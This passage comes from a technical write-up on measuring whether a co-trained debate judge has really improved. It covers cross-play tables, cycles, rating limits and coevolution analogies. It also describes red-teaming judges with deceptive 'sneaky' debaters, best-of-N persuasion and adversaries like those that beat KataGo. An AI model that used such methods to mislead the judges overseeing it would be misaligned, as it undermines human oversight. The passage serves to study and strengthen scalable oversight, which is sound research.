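To divide the change between the two sides, start at the top left cell, A(1,1), and go to the bottom right cell, A(3,3), changing one side at a time. There are two ways to do this. If the debaters change first, the route passes through A(1,3):

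debaters' part = A(1,3) − A(1,1)

judge's part = A(3,3) − A(1,3)

If the judge changes first, it passes through A(3,1):

judge's part = A(3,1) − A(1,1)

debaters' part = A(3,3) − A(3,1)

On either route the two parts add up to the change in same-checkpoint accuracy.

| Run | Change in accuracy | Debaters change first: debaters + judge | Judge changes first: judge + debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | +1 | −12 + 13 | +9 − 8 |
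| Tracking | +4 | −8 + 12 | −8 + 12 |
| Easier debaters | +8 | +8 + 0 | 0 + 8 |

In the real-gain run, the judge's part is +13 points against the final debaters and +9 against the original ones, so the judge improved by roughly the same amount on both measures. In the easier-debaters run, the judge's part is 0 against both. In the tracking run, it is +12 against the final debaters and −8 against the original ones, so the judge became much better at judging the final debaters and much worse at judging the original ones.

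Averaging the two orders gives the judge +2 points in the tracking run, which doesn't match the result from either order.

### When the two orders disagree

The amount by which the two orders disagree about the judge's part is

gap = A(3,3) − A(1,3) − A(3,1) + A(1,1)

The gap is 4 points for the real-gain run, 20 for the tracking run and 0 for the run with easier debaters. A large positive gap means judges do best with debaters from the same point in training, which is the pattern tracking produces.

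A moderate gap can also arise without tracking, because accuracy is a logistic function of skill and rises fastest near 50%. In the invented run from the first section, the judge had no special fit to any debater, and its skill rose by exactly 1. It gained 14 points against the original debaters (75% to 89%) and 23 against the final ones (52% to 75%), a gap of 9 points that comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

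Converting each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting corrects this. The judge's part in that run is then 1.0 in both orders. In the real-gain run it is 0.57 and 0.48, so most of the 4-point gap there also came from curvature. In the tracking run it is +0.56 and −0.36, so the disagreement remains. If only general skill had changed, the judge's part would have the same sign in both orders, so opposite signs strongly indicate tracking, provided that both differences are larger than the noise.

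The judge may still be tracking the debaters even if its part doesn't change sign between the two orders. Suppose the final judge had scored 70% on the original debates, the same as the first judge, but 71% against the final debaters, where the first judge scored 58%. The judge's part would be 0 in one order and +13 points in the other. The judge would have lost no accuracy on the original debates, but what it learned would help only against the final debaters. How useful that is depends on how closely future debaters resemble them.

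Because the gap combines four cells, it is noisier than any of them. With 500 questions per cell, the standard error is about two points for a cell near 70% and about four points for the gap, if the verdicts in different cells are unrelated. Detecting a 10-point gap with 80% probability takes about 660 questions per cell, and a 5-point gap takes about 2,600, twice as many as detecting a judge's part of the same size. Using the same questions in every cell and calculating the gap separately for each question usually reduces the number needed, as it did when comparing two judges.

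### Using all the cells

The corners use only four of the nine cells. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe a way to use the whole table. They were writing about agents tested on tasks, but a judge tested on debates fits the same scheme. Each judge gets a skill score, which is the average of its row, and each debater checkpoint gets a difficulty score from the average of its column. Whatever these averages fail to explain is the residual:

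residual(i, j) = A(i, j) − row average − column average + overall average

| Run | Average of judge 1, judge 2, judge 3 | Residuals on the diagonal | Residuals elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 64.0, 69.7, 75.0 | +0.2 to +1.2 | −1.1 to +0.2 |
| Tracking | 64.3, 64.7, 65.7 | +6.2 to +7.6 | −4.4 to −3.1 |
| Easier debaters | 74.0, 74.0, 74.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the real-gain run, the judge's average rises by 11 points and the residuals are small. In the tracking run, the average hardly moves and almost all of the change is in the residuals. Averages and residuals are easier to read than nine raw numbers, and they are nearly necessary for a table of 100 cells, where noise alone will probably put at least one cell off by about five points. The same calculation works on log-odds when the accuracies cover a wide range.

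### Current individuals, ancestral opponents and master tournaments

Researchers in evolutionary computing worked out much of this with robots and simple games. In the 1990s Cliff and Miller introduced a test called "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO. After a run, the best individual of each generation competes against the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one. In the judge's table, this fills the diagonal and the cells below it. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament adds opponents from later generations, which fills the rest of the table. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes the master tournament as a variation on CIAO.

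The three kinds of progress from the first section, local, historical and global, correspond to different comparisons in the table.

| Kind of progress | Comparison | Real gain | Tracking | Easier debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Judge 3 against judge 2, both on debaters 3 | +6 | +13 | 0 |
| Historical | Judge 3 against judge 1, both on debaters 1 | +9 | −8 | 0 |
| Global, in part | Judge 2 against judge 1, both on debaters 3 | +7 | −1 | 0 |

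The last comparison is the most demanding because neither judge had trained with debaters 3, which did not exist when the program saved judge 2. If judge 2 does better than its predecessor on their debates, it has learned something that carries over to new opponents. The corner design can't show this because it leaves out the middle judge. The evidence for global progress is still only partial, since debaters 3 are descended from the ones judge 2 trained with. Opponents from outside the run are a stronger test.

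The robot studies' methods need adapting before they are applied to judges. To measure historical progress, Simione and Nolfi tested whether robots did better against ancient opponents than against current ones, which is a comparison along a row. This works for predators and prey but can fail for debates. In the easier-debaters run, judge 3 scores 70% against the original debaters and 78% against the current ones. By the row test, it would seem to have got worse since the start, although both scores come from the same judge. Judges should instead be compared down a column, where different judges face the same debaters.

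To measure global progress, Simione and Nolfi tested predators and prey from every 10,000th generation against the opponents of generation 150,000, in five repetitions of the experiment. Under the plain algorithm, in which each population evolved against the other, they found no evidence of historical or global progress. They also designed an algorithm that let a small group evolve against ten opponents, then discarded robots that had gained against those ten but did badly against the rest of the population. With this algorithm, global progress continued until about generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. Ordinary co-training looks more like the plain algorithm, because both sides learn from their current opponents. However, a co-trained judge has one advantage over the robots, because it also learns from correct answers.

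In an earlier experiment, Nolfi and Floreano evolved robots against an archive of past champions. The robots became steadily better against opponents in the archive, but they were less effective overall than robots evolved without it. Similarly, a judge that trains on old debates as well as new ones, so that it doesn't forget, could do well in every cell below the diagonal without being any better prepared for new opponents. The cells above the diagonal are a better test of such a judge because they pair it with debaters from later checkpoints.

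### What cycles look like

If a run goes in circles, the corners may miss it completely. Suppose the debaters rely on invented quotations, switch to very long arguments once the judge has learned to distrust the quotations, and switch back once it has forgotten. The table might be:

| | Debaters 1 | Debaters 2 | Debaters 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| **Judge 2** | 55 | 70 | 55 |
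| **Judge 3** | 70 | 55 | 70 |

All four corners of the grid are 70%, so the judge's part is 0 in both orders and the gap is 0. The changes during the run appear only in the middle row and column.

In a larger table, this kind of cycling should appear as diagonal stripes, while steady progress appears as a smooth change in shade from one side to the other. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players to see whether real plots look like this. In their simplest version, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations. The stripes were visible, though blurring the image to remove small features made them clearer.

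Published plots are much messier. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22, of which eight showed progress, four showed none and ten were "tartan", an irregular patchwork of rectangles. None had regular stripes. Other researchers had sometimes taken a tartan pattern as a sign of cycling, but the rock-paper-scissors experiments showed that random drift can also produce it.

They advise backing up the plot with a measurement specific to the game. For instance, they recorded the generations in which one population's best player strongly favoured paper or the other's strongly favoured rock, and the repeating sequence was easy to see. The equivalent in debate is to count, at each checkpoint, how often the debaters use a known tactic, such as an invented quotation, and how often it fools the judge. If both counts rise and fall more than once, that is far better evidence of cycling than a pattern in a 10-by-10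 grid.

### Time-shift experiments

Biologists run the same kind of cross-play on bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. They freeze samples of both while the two evolve together, and later thaw them and expose bacteria from one date to phages from another. They mix dates because the Red Queen effect can hide change in pairs from the same date, as *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains.

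*Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution* describes the two results that biologists expect from such an experiment. Fitness against a fixed opponent either rises from past to present to future populations, or peaks in the population that lived alongside that opponent. The middle columns of the first two tables show both patterns. Against debaters 2, the judges from the real-gain run score 64%, 70% and 75%, while those from the tracking run score 61%, 72% and 61%.

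Both patterns have been observed in bacteria and the phages that infect them. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) reviews a laboratory experiment in which bacteria were most resistant to ancestral phages and least resistant to phages from 15 bacterial generations later. Judge 2 in the real-gain run shows the same pattern, scoring 74% against the earlier debaters and 65% against the later ones. On the leaves of horse chestnut trees, by contrast, phages had adapted to recent bacteria and lost some of their ability to infect older ones. They were best at infecting bacteria from a month or two earlier and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier.

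The lag in the horse chestnut result could occur in debate too. A co-trained judge learns from debates that the debaters have already written, so it may score highest against debaters from slightly before its own checkpoint. That score would be just below the diagonal, and comparing the diagonal with more distant cells would understate how closely the judge tracks the debaters.

The results of these studies also depend heavily on how far apart the samples are. In one experiment, researchers revived water fleas and a bacterial parasite from different layers of lake sediment and found that the parasite did best against hosts from its own layer. They proposed, and supported with a model, that the layers were too far apart in time to capture how fast the two were adapting to each other. Samples that are too close together can also mislead. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* warns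 that fluctuating selection, the biologists' term for cycling, can look like steady progress over a short period. Three checkpoints taken while the judge is relearning an old skill would give a table much like the one for real gain. The safest choice is to include both neighbouring checkpoints and checkpoints from opposite ends of the run.

Biologists have a statistical method for these tables that would suit debates too. In *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, the researchers tested phages from days 1, 4 and 9 of an infection on bacteria from the same three days, and labelled each of the nine pairings "past", "present" or "future". They then fitted a model of the log-odds of infection that estimated the effect of the label while allowing for differences between days and between repetitions of the experiment. For a judge, the equivalent is

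log-odds of a correct verdict = judge's skill + debaters' effect + question's effect + c × (1 if same checkpoint, otherwise 0)

The coefficient c, which corresponds to f in the first section's model, estimates how much better judges do with debaters from the same point in training. Fitting c to individual verdicts uses all the cells at once and works even if some are empty.

### The DeepMind heat map

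Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to study the debaters rather than the judge. They matched Alice and Bob with copies of each other from 5% of training earlier or later, in a run where Bob was limited to 100 words. Their heat map of the results has Alice's checkpoints as columns and Bob's as rows, and the colour of each cell shows how often Alice won.

Alice's win rate against a fixed Bob (along the rows) rose until about 40% of the way through her training. When Alice was fixed (down the columns), her win rate fell over roughly the first 25% of Bob's training. After those points, neither trend was consistent. Alice's accuracy on validation problems also levelled off around the 40% point, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

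This band design needs 61 pairings instead of 441 for a run saved every 5%. A narrow band is good at finding when learning stops, but it can't show whether early gains were general because it never pairs distant checkpoints, such as Alice at 35% of training and Bob at 5%. If the players were cycling slowly, each would keep beating the opponent's recent past, and the band would show progress that never stopped. Progress did stop, which is some evidence against a long cycle later in the run, but a cycle shorter than the 5% spacing could look like noise.

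The numbers in the heat map are win rates, and a player can win more often by being right or by misleading the judge. The judge was also frozen, so two axes were enough. With a co-trained judge, each result depends on three things that change, and the table becomes a cube:

A(i, a, b) = accuracy of judge i on debates between proposer a and critic b

With ten checkpoints, testing every combination of proposer, critic and judge takes 100 sets of debates and 1,000 sets of verdicts. Using only the original and final checkpoints takes four sets of debates, one for each combination of proposer and critic, and eight sets of verdicts. This gives four measurements of the judge's gain, one for each set of debates. A gain that appears only with the final critic suggests that the judge has adapted to that critic's habits. A gain in all four sets is much better evidence that it has learned to judge.

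In this set-up, the cells should also include the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates, because better proposals raise judge accuracy on their own. That alone could explain the rise along each row of the easier-debaters table.

### Why one rating can hide a cycle

A single rating for each checkpoint, like those chess players have, would summarize the many cells, but Balduzzi and colleagues show that such ratings can hide which player beats which. In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get the same Elo rating. The ratings then predict an even match between any two different moves, although one always beats the other.

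The same thing happened, less neatly, with programs that play Go. Two versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen formed a cycle, and the ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches:

| Match | Actual win rate of the first player | Elo's prediction | Prediction with an extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) v AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
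| AlphaGo (policy network) v Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The extra term comes from Balduzzi and colleagues, who gave each player two more numbers, c and d, besides its rating r:

probability that i beats j = σ(r_i − r_j + c_i d_j − d_i c_j)

The two products can favour i over j, j over k and k over i at once, which a difference between ratings can't do.

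Ratings can describe a set of results exactly if and only if, for every three players, the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first add up to zero. If three debaters form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, the sum is 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, and no set of ratings will fit.

Judges don't play each other, so the smallest cycle in an accuracy table involves two judges and two debaters. In the tracking run, judge 1 does well against debaters 1 but is misled by debaters 3, while judge 3 does well against debaters 3 but is misled by debaters 1. The gap described earlier, calculated in log-odds, tests for this cycle. It is zero when a skill for each judge and a difficulty for each debater explain all four results.

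The averages behind a rating also depend on which opponents are in the table. In the tracking run, judge 3's average is 1.3 points above judge 1's. If the team had saved five nearly identical copies of the final debaters instead of one, judge 3's average would be 70.4% and judge 1's would be 63%, and a judge with no general improvement would seem to have gained more than seven points. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that Elo ratings have the same weakness, and propose Nash averaging, a weighting that leaves the scores unchanged when a duplicate is added. For a judge's table, spacing the checkpoints evenly and printing the full table is usually enough.

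Cycles among debaters can also be counted directly. *JiangJun* (2023), about a program for Chinese chess, makes a grid with a 1 wherever the row player tends to beat the column player and a 0 elsewhere, then multiplies the grid by itself twice. Each number on the diagonal of the result is the number of three-player cycles through that player. Only pairs with a clear winner should go into the grid, because closely matched players can form cycles by chance. If coin tosses decided who was ahead in each pair, a quarter of all groups of three would form a cycle, so ten equally good checkpoints would show about 30 cycles among their 120 groups.

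Ratings can still be useful. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that cycles occur in games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, but that the ordinary ranking still holds for many players, so if A beats B, A also beats the players B beats. Once the table exists, it is easy to check whether a debate run is similar by comparing the accuracy that the ratings predict for each cell with the judge's actual accuracy. In the tracking run, the averages predict that judge 3 will score about 66% against the final debaters and 65% against the original ones, but it actually scored 74% and 62%.

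## Testing the judge against debaters it never trained with

Every debater in the accuracy table comes from the judge's own run. If the final judge does better than earlier judges against all of them, it has made historical progress. But these debaters are a small, closely related sample of those someone could train, and the final judge has learned from most of their debates.

Research on the board game Go shows how much testing against new opponents can matter. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, yet an adversary, an opponent specially trained to beat it, won 97% of games against a 2022 version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weakness over nine rounds. In each round KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only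 a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new adversary that had never met the intermediate versions, and it won 81% of its games against the final one. KataGo was examining 512 positions before each move, when about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

There are three ways to test a judge against debaters it hasn't trained with. All of them use a frozen copy of the latest judge and held-out questions with known answers, and each usually takes more resources than the one above it.

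| Test | Opponent | What to report | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | The current debater, using the most convincing of N arguments | Accuracy lost as N grows | The debater doesn't often write arguments that exploit the judge |
| Cross-run play | Debaters from a run with another random seed or base model | Share of the judge's gain that remains | The gain doesn't depend on one run's debaters |
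| New opponent | A debater trained from the starting model against the frozen judge | Accuracy lost as training continues, beside the same curve for the starting judge | Misleading the judge now takes more training |

### Why an archive of old debaters is not enough

Training the judge against an archive of every past debater would take fewer resources, but this approach left Nolfi and Floreano's robots worse overall. According to Simione and Nolfi, this is probably because having to do well against a growing list of old opponents pushes a population to settle early on a passable strategy. The population then adds few new kinds of opponent to the archive, and the robots overfit to those already there.

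Random opponents, by contrast, are always new but never get stronger. Simione and Nolfi cite work on the board game Othello in which players trained against random opponents ended up much weaker than those trained against a small, selective archive. A useful test opponent must therefore be unfamiliar and strong.

Simione and Nolfi's own algorithm holds back some opponents for validation, much as researchers hold back questions. Each population has 80 robots. In each phase, ten robots evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents. The program then scores the 80 original robots and the ten evolved ones against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80. Scoring against the 70 opponents that took no part in the phase weeds out robots that have adapted only to the other ten.

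The plain algorithm let the robots evolve against all 80 opponents, held none back, and produced no lasting progress. A simplified version held opponents back but did not try to choose ten that differed from each other, and its global progress still lasted about 100,000 generations. Holding opponents back therefore seems to matter more than how many the robots meet.

For a co-trained judge, the equivalent is to train it against some debaters and keep an update only if its accuracy also holds up against others. Because results against these validation debaters affect which version of the judge is kept, the final test needs a third group. Debaters, like questions, therefore need to be split into training, validation and test sets.

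### Picking the most convincing of N arguments

Best-of-N selection requires no training. On each held-out question, the debater writes N arguments, the frozen judge scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. Raising N makes the debater stronger. The image experiment similarly varied its agents' strength by changing how carefully they chose among possible plays.

In two-choice debates, researchers can select only for the debater defending the wrong answer, which gives a pessimistic figure, or for both debaters, which is closer to what self-play would do. The invented figures below use the pessimistic version:

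| Arguments to choose from | Starting judge | Final judge, run A | Final judge, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 70% | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 65% | 76% | 63% |

The two final judges look equally good in ordinary debates. But judge A loses only 4 points under selection, while judge B loses 17 and ends up below the starting judge.

A single pool of arguments is enough for the whole curve. If the pool holds N arguments, ranked from 1 (least convincing) to N (most convincing), and the debater draws n of them with replacement, the chance that it ends up using the argument with rank r is

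(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no drawn argument ranks above r, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. With a pool of 50, the top argument has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The estimate gets noisier as n grows because it depends on fewer arguments.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, published the most thorough use of this method in 2026. Its researchers measured proposal accuracy to forecast what debate training would do without running the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and its probability of answering "yes" was the score. The main experiment used 28 programming problems,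 visual puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because Sonnet solved them only some of the time.

Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, the judge accepted a larger share of solutions, but fewer of the selected solutions were correct, which is judge hacking without any training. Adding a critic reversed this effect on the programming problems, even though the judge was the same. A best-of-N result therefore describes a judge in a particular debate format, and researchers need to repeat the test if the format changes.

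Selecting the strongest critique instead of a typical one made no detectable difference to accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques did help when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them. Anyone who tests a judge this way should include averaging as a control, because some of the benefit of more samples may come from a less noisy score rather than stronger arguments.

The cost depends heavily on the format. Arcadia's full tree took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, plus about $3 for judging. Rebuttals accounted for 95% of those calls, so stopping after the critiques would cost roughly $25 per question if all calls cost about the same. Simultaneous debate, in which each debater writes one argument without seeing the other's, is far cheaper. In this format, which Anthropic used in a 2023 experiment, generating 50 arguments for each side takes 100 calls,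 and pairing them gives 2,500 debates.

Best-of-N's main weakness is that it can only find arguments the debater already writes fairly often. If one argument in 10,000 uses a tactic that always fools the judge, a pool of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. In reinforcement learning, the debater needs to sample the tactic only a few times before it starts to become common, and can then use it on every question. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge that their method can't show this kind of generalisation. They regard a good result as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. A bad result is more informative, since a judge that fails against the best of 20 samples will very probably fail against a trained debater.

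*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* used a variant that fixes the share of correct solutions at half. The verifier picked its favourite from n solutions to a mathematics problem, and the researchers recorded how often that pick was correct. Its accuracy rose from round to round. But each round's verifier chose among solutions by the same round's prover, so the test covers only the diagonal of the accuracy table, and accuracy may have risen because the solutions became easier to tell apart. Giving every verifier the same pool of solutions would have ruled this out.

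### Debaters from another run

For cross-run play, researchers repeat the whole co-training run with a different random seed, freeze the final models from both runs and have each judge read the other run's debates. Suppose the results are these (again invented):

| | Debaters from run 1 | Debaters from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting judge** | 66% | 67% |
| **Final judge from run 1** | 78% | 70% |
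| **Final judge from run 2** | 71% | 79% |

Each final judge is 12 points better than the starting judge against its own debaters, but the two judges are only 3 and 5 points better against the other run's debaters. About a third of the improvement carries over, and the rest is tracking. If nearly all of it had carried over, the judges would have learned something that doesn't depend on one run's debaters.

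As in the accuracy table, the comparison has to be made within a column, between judges facing the same debaters. Simione and Nolfi tested predators from their full algorithm against prey from separate experiments that used the plain algorithm. The predators did better against those prey than against the prey they had evolved with, and the researchers concluded that the full algorithm produces better robots. That may be right, but the prey they had evolved with could also have been harder to catch because they had adapted to those particular predators. Testing predators from both algorithms on the same prey would separate the two explanations.

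Debaters from a second run with the same model, questions and settings will probably learn many of the same tactics. Debaters built on a different base model are a better test, although they may write so differently that the judge has trouble for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Comparing the trained judge with the starting judge helps here too, because both have to read the same unfamiliar debates.

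A full extra run takes a lot of compute, but a careful team needs one anyway to see how much its results vary between seeds. The team can also use the debaters from the control run with a frozen judge, without extra training.

The larger limitation is that debaters from another run had no chance to learn this judge's weaknesses, so testing against them can make the judge look much safer than it is. Tseng and colleagues saw this problem in Go when they built a program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. The adversary that had beaten KataGo in 97% of games won only 2.5% against the new program, which examined 512 positions per move. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the program now examined 65,536 positions per move.

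### Training a new debater against the frozen judge

The most demanding test is to fix the judge and then let a debater learn its weaknesses. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for fixing the judge first. In its game, a prover tries to convince a verifier that the answer to a question is "yes", whatever the truth. The verifier is sound if no prover can trick it into accepting a false "yes". Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits to its strategy before it sees the questions, and the prover then responds as well as it can, the game's equilibria are exactly those in which the verifier can check proofs reliably. If the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to tell the verifier nothing useful.

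After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to convince it. Verifiers trained against self-interested provers withstood these messages, while those trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. The networks were small and the tasks simple, such as deciding whether an image contains a blue plus sign.

With language models, the procedure looks like this:

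1. Freeze the latest judge, with the prompt, number of votes and length of reasoning that it will have in use.
2. Take the debater model as it was before debate training and train it with this judge's verdicts as the reward, for at least as many steps as the original debaters had.
3. At regular intervals, have the new debater argue held-out questions and record the judge's accuracy.
4. Train another new debater in the same way against the starting judge.
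5. Repeat both with different seeds.

The test produces two curves, one for the starting judge and one for the final judge, showing how much accuracy each loses as the new debaters train against it. If the starting judge loses 10 points after 500 steps and the final judge loses 10 points only after 4,000, misleading the final judge takes about eight times as much training. If the curves look alike, co-training has not made the judge harder to mislead, however well it performs against its own debaters.

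A debater rewarded for any win may improve mainly at defending true answers, which would raise the judge's accuracy and hide its weaknesses. Researchers can look for the worst case by rewarding the new debater only when it wins with a wrong answer. This requires knowing the correct answers to the training questions as well as the test questions.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, from OpenAI, took this approach in 2024. Its sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, needed more steps to succeed in each later round, which suggested that the verifier was improving. But the sneaky and helpful provers were one model with different instructions, so the helpful role might have hindered the sneaky one. The researchers therefore trained separate sneaky provers against verifiers from five rounds, using three different rewards, and counted the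 steps until each prover found an exploit, up to 8,000.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result within 8,000 steps |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | No attacker succeeded after round 0 |
| One thousandth | Two of the three kinds of attacker kept succeeding until round 4 |

Size here means pretraining compute. If an attacker reaches the 8,000-step limit without succeeding, its result is "more than 8,000 steps", and averaging it in as 8,000 could make the judge look weaker than it is.

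A separate experiment showed why using several rewards was worthwhile. The researchers trained verifiers against provers rewarded only for being convincing. Provers with that reward generally took longer to exploit the verifiers in later rounds, but the verifiers' resistance to attackers with the other two rewards rose only sometimes. A judge tested only against the kind of debater it trained with could likewise pass just because it had learned to resist that kind.

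Training a new opponent can take far less compute than training the system it attacks. The new Go adversary used less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the final KataGo, presumably including KataGo's original training. Within the nine rounds, however, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as retraining KataGo, so anyone planning to test a judge at every checkpoint should expect to spend most of their compute on new debaters. It is better to test only the starting and final judges against well-trained debaters than to test ten checkpoints against debaters too weak to find any flaws.

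### When the new debater fails

A new debater may fail to mislead the judge because the judge is strong or because the debater is weak, and the accuracy curve is flat in both cases. Kim and Lee (2026) ran into this problem in a small replication of OpenAI's experiment, reported in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Their provers were based on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and their verifier on Qwen2, with 1.5 billion. They planned to end each round of prover training when the verifier scored the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as highly as the helpful prover's solutions. In round 4, the sneaky prover still hadn't caught up after eight passes through the training data, so they stopped.

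Some evidence suggests the verifier had improved. The same recipe had apparently worked in earlier rounds, so the round 4 verifier was harder for this prover to fool than its predecessors. But the prover, Llama 2, was weak and solved only 9.6% of the test problems before training. Kim and Lee trained it with rank-1 LoRA, which adjusts a model through a very small number of added weights, and the sneaky and helpful roles shared those weights. They did help the sneaky prover by telling it the correct answer to avoid.

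The stopping rule also allows a third explanation. The sneaky prover had to match the helpful prover's score, so it would have failed if the helpful prover had become more convincing, even if the verifier had not changed. Counting how many wrong solutions the verifier accepts at a fixed threshold would avoid this problem. Even a strong verifier would not have made the run a success, because the prover trained this way solved 22.3% of the test problems, compared with 57.0% for a model rewarded for correct answers. Kim and Lee's main proposal, to separate solving a problem from explaining the solution, avoids this loss of accuracy.

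The Go experiments suggest that attackers fail fairly often because of problems in their own training. Three of the nine adversaries in the repeated training did poorly against the version of KataGo they had each trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues think that these adversaries got stuck during training. They doubt that the three KataGo versions were especially strong, because the ninth adversary later beat all of them, even when KataGo searched deeply.

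If a new debater fails a third of the time against a weak judge and always fails against a strong one, a single failure triples the odds that the judge is strong. Starting from even odds, one failure raises the probability that the judge is strong to 75%, and three independent failures raise it to 96%. But failures with the same model, reward and settings are not independent, since all three debaters can get stuck in the same place. Testing with different kinds of debaters therefore gives more evidence than repeating the same one.

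The starting judge in step 4 serves as a positive control, a case in which the attack ought to work. If the new debater can't mislead even that judge, the test shows nothing about the final one. If it can, these further checks help to separate a strong judge from a weak debater:

| Check | If the judge is strong | If the debater was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Train for several times as long | Accuracy stays level | Accuracy starts to fall |
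| Change the debater's model, starting point or reward | Every version fails | At least one succeeds |
| Start from a debater that misled an earlier judge | It fails to adapt | It recovers |
| Have the judge score a very large pool of wrong arguments | It rejects nearly all of them | It accepts some that the debater never learned to write |

KataGo failed the third check. After its developer added positions from the original attack to the program's training, the original adversary stopped winning, with 0 wins in 50 games against one version. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that after about 1,155 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a version of KataGo that was searching more deeply than before. The renewed attack took more compute per win than the attack on the undefended program, so the defence had some value.

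Two failed attacks can wrongly suggest that a system is robust, even when they have different starting points. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against the final KataGo, one starting from an early copy of the original adversary and the other from the finished version. Both stopped improving when KataGo searched deeply. The better-documented one won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Deep search had not made KataGo safe, though, because the ninth adversary, which had trained for much longer, won 42% of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

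A judge that reasons at length or votes many times may likewise stay accurate against short attacks but lose accuracy against longer ones. Researchers who report a failed attack should therefore state how hard they tried, for example that five debaters from two base models, each trained for 10,000 steps, lowered the judge's accuracy by no more than 2 points. That result is a lower bound on how far the judge can be misled, since a better attacker could mislead it further.

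## Measuring progress on questions without known answers

Every test so far compares the judge's verdicts with known answers, but debate training is meant for supervising models where nobody knows the answers. Kenton and colleagues note that a team with the answers would use them as the reward and not need a judge. Their examples of tasks that need one include summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing one value against another. Even an answer key doesn't cover every part of a task. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, and a mathematical solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists measuring progress without known answers among the fundamental challenges of scalable oversight, because people by definition struggle to evaluate the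 tasks that need such oversight.

### From checkable to uncheckable questions

A team can measure its judge's performance only on questions whose answers it can check, and has to infer from those results how the judge does on the rest. That inference depends on at least five assumptions.

| Premise | How it could fail | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge improved on the checked questions | It was only tracking its own debaters | Cross-play and newly trained opponents |
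| Its skill carries over to other subjects | It learned cues typical of one collection of questions | Freeze and transfer |
| Debaters that train on the unchecked questions find no new ways to mislead it | They learn to flatter it, which never paid in mathematics | Freeze and transfer, in part |
| Its skill carries over to harder questions | It was solving the easier ones by itself | Expert labels |
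| It notices flaws in the unchecked material itself | Long transcripts hide errors that short answers don't | Planted errors |

If each of five premises has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones above it are true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

Nothing in the right-hand column tests the difference that makes a question uncheckable. Kenton and colleagues suspect that when a question has no objectively true answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. Success in competition mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will do on value judgements, and somewhat better evidence for problems such as engineering calculations that are too long to check.

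A stronger model could instead give its own verdicts on the unchecked questions. This avoids the inference but requires the stronger model to be right.

### Freezing the judge and moving to a new task

Radhakrishnan's proposal in the Anthropic update of 2023 was to take a task with known answers and treat it as if it had none:

1. Gather several tasks with reliable answers, hold one back, and co-train the judge and debaters on the others.
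2. Check that the judge has improved on held-out questions from the training tasks.
3. Freeze the judge and train a debater on the task held back, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The update suggests that this debater should not share weights with the earlier one.
4. Open the answers to that task and score the verdicts.

Because the judge can't learn during the third step, any improvement in its verdicts has to come from the debates. Radhakrishnan hoped that the verdicts would become reliable once the debaters had learned to argue well in the new subject.

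The co-trained judge's accuracy on the new task needs to be compared with that of the original judge, frozen from the start and tested in the same procedure, and with that of a judge trained on the new task's own answers. If the co-trained judge reaches 70%, the frozen judge 62%, and the judge trained on the answers 78%, about half of the possible gain has carried over.

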